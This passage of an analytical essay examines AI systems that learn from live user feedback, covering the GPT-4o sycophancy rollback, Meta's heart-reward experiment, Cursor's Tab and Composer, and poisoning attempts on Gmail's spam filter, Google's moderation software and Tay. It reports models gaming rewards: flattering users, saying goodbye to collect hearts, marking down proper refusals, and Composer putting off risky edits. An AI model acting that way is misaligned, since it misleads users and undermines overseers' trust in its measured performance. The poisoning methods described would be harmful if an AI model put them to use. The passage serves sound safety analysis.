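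The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored the new version for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if each sent only one message a week, ChatGPT would have received more than 140 million messages during those two days.

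The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It also changed memory and added more recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

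The case is evidence about a mismeasured loss, not about adversarial users, because people can honestly give a thumbs up to an answer that is bad for them. A learner could have almost no regret as measured by those ratings and still become more sycophantic, because the recorded loss would leave out the harm.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a similar reason. A live comparison can't detect harm that doesn't show up in what it measures. In its comparison, the company looked at ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it.

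Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of positive signals from users. It later called the release the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good.

### Training on live reactions

A Meta experiment isolates the effect of user reactions more clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI, would receive a heart emoji from users. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

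| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Two versions of the model were trained with hearts as a reward. The one with more weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when users didn't want to leave, sometimes in every reply. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without that reward.

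Only about one reply in 1,000 originally received a heart, so the 28% increase meant about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Replies containing "bye" rose by about 2,100 per 100,000. Han and colleagues summarise the method as raising hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with that increase scored 16% lower on helpfulness. They consider the middle version a better balance.

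The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues instead relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. Even honest feedback of this kind can push a model towards answering harmful requests.

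Cursor's Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, also learns from live reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. With an update every 1.5 to 2 hours, k is between 25 and 33 million, far more than in the Sangfor example. But an unwanted suggestion does little more than distract a programmer for a moment, so Tab comes close to the low-stakes condition, under which it is acceptable to correct mistakes after they happen.

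A simplified version of Tab's reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so the model should show nothing when p is lower. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total.

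Cursor deliberately gave Tab zero reward for staying silent, but it accidentally left a similar gap in Composer's reward that let the model put off risky edits. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer's rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the change and adjusted the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want to get something done and object when they can't. This is plausible for code, since a programmer soon notices a missing edit, but less convincing for a chatbot, because users may like the behaviour that causes the problem, as the GPT-4o update shows. Long tasks may also weaken the argument. Composer now usually receives feedback within an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before checking in with the user. Feedback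 would then be clearer but less frequent, so a fault could last longer.

Researchers were testing learning from public use before these products existed. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) presented a chatbot on a public website in the United States and called for learning methods robust to adversarial behaviour. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) then trained a new version on the resulting conversations and feedback. People rated it above its predecessor, but the conversations still revealed problems. The study compared the new version with a fixed earlier model after one round of retraining, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if hostile users kept responding to each update.

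### Release tests and missing failures

These developers report no formal guarantee, such as a regret bound or a limit on the number of mistakes between updates, for systems that learn after deployment. They rely instead on tests before release, such as Sangfor's minimum scores and Cursor's checks on new versions of Composer. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to block bad releases, but only alongside checks for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

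Tests on known inputs can stop a version that does worse on those inputs, but they provide no worst-case guarantee. They may also miss a known type of harm if nobody has written a test for it, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI.

The companies also choose which failures to describe. A change in ChatGPT's tone affects people across many subjects, so it is relatively easy to notice. If a few ratings train a model to make a false claim, as in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the change might affect only people who ask about one subject. None of the accounts above reports a successful attack of that kind. The safeguards may be working, but it is also possible that nobody noticed an attack or that a company kept one private.

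### Attempts to corrupt earlier systems

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". Google observed at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them made the filter worse.

Bursztein's recommended defences include limiting how much of the training data any small group of accounts can supply, comparing each new filter with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring the new one to classify a fixed set of important examples correctly. The first defence resembles the theorems on false feedback, whose bounds depend on how many accounts a manipulator controls. Bursztein notes that limits per account also encourage attackers to create or buy more accounts.

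He also advises giving attackers as little feedback as possible about how the filter judged their messages, and delaying any feedback they do get. In strategic classification theory, however, a service can do better by announcing its rule. That result assumes that the service knows how users can disguise themselves and later learns the correct classifications. Gmail can't count on either when the attack is of a new kind and spammers are also filing reports.

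A 2016 campaign against Google received a lot of attention but probably had little effect. On 22 September, a thread on the message board 4chan called for "Operation Google", in which people would replace racist slurs with the names of technology companies. Andrew Couts of the Daily Dot explained that the plan was to teach Google's moderation software to associate the company's name with abuse. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* also describes this aim and reports that various Twitter accounts were using the code.

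The campaign was aimed at Conversation AI, a project that came before Perspective, Google's tool for scoring abusive comments. Google released Perspective only in February 2017, according to *Google rolls out AI tool to combat online trolls* (2017). Later accounts often name Perspective as the target. For example, *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) describes the campaign as a deliberate attack on Perspective designed to poison its models.

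*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) measured how far the campaign spread. On the 4chan board where it began, the word "google" appeared at more than five times its normal rate on the first day, but the burst had ended by 26 September. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only five of about three million sampled tweets on its busiest day, though that count would miss people who used the code words without a hashtag. The study did not measure the campaign's effect on Google's software.

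Even a larger campaign might not have reached the training data. THE Journal's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017) explains that Perspective learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers, and could improve with corrections from users. A coded insult on Twitter would not have affected it unless someone collected and labelled the tweet. If a reviewer recognised the insult and labelled it as abusive, the label would have been correct, but the filter could still have learned to score harmless mentions of Google as more abusive.

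Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous example, though it shows less about learning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and expected it to improve through contact with users. Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* states that Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had tested Tay under various conditions and with diverse groups of users but had overlooked this attack.

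Microsoft did not explain how the attack on its chatbot Tay worked. Many people believed that users asked Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary, but PCWorld noted at the time that Microsoft had not confirmed this. If Tay only repeated what users told it to say, a chatbot that never learned could have failed the same way.
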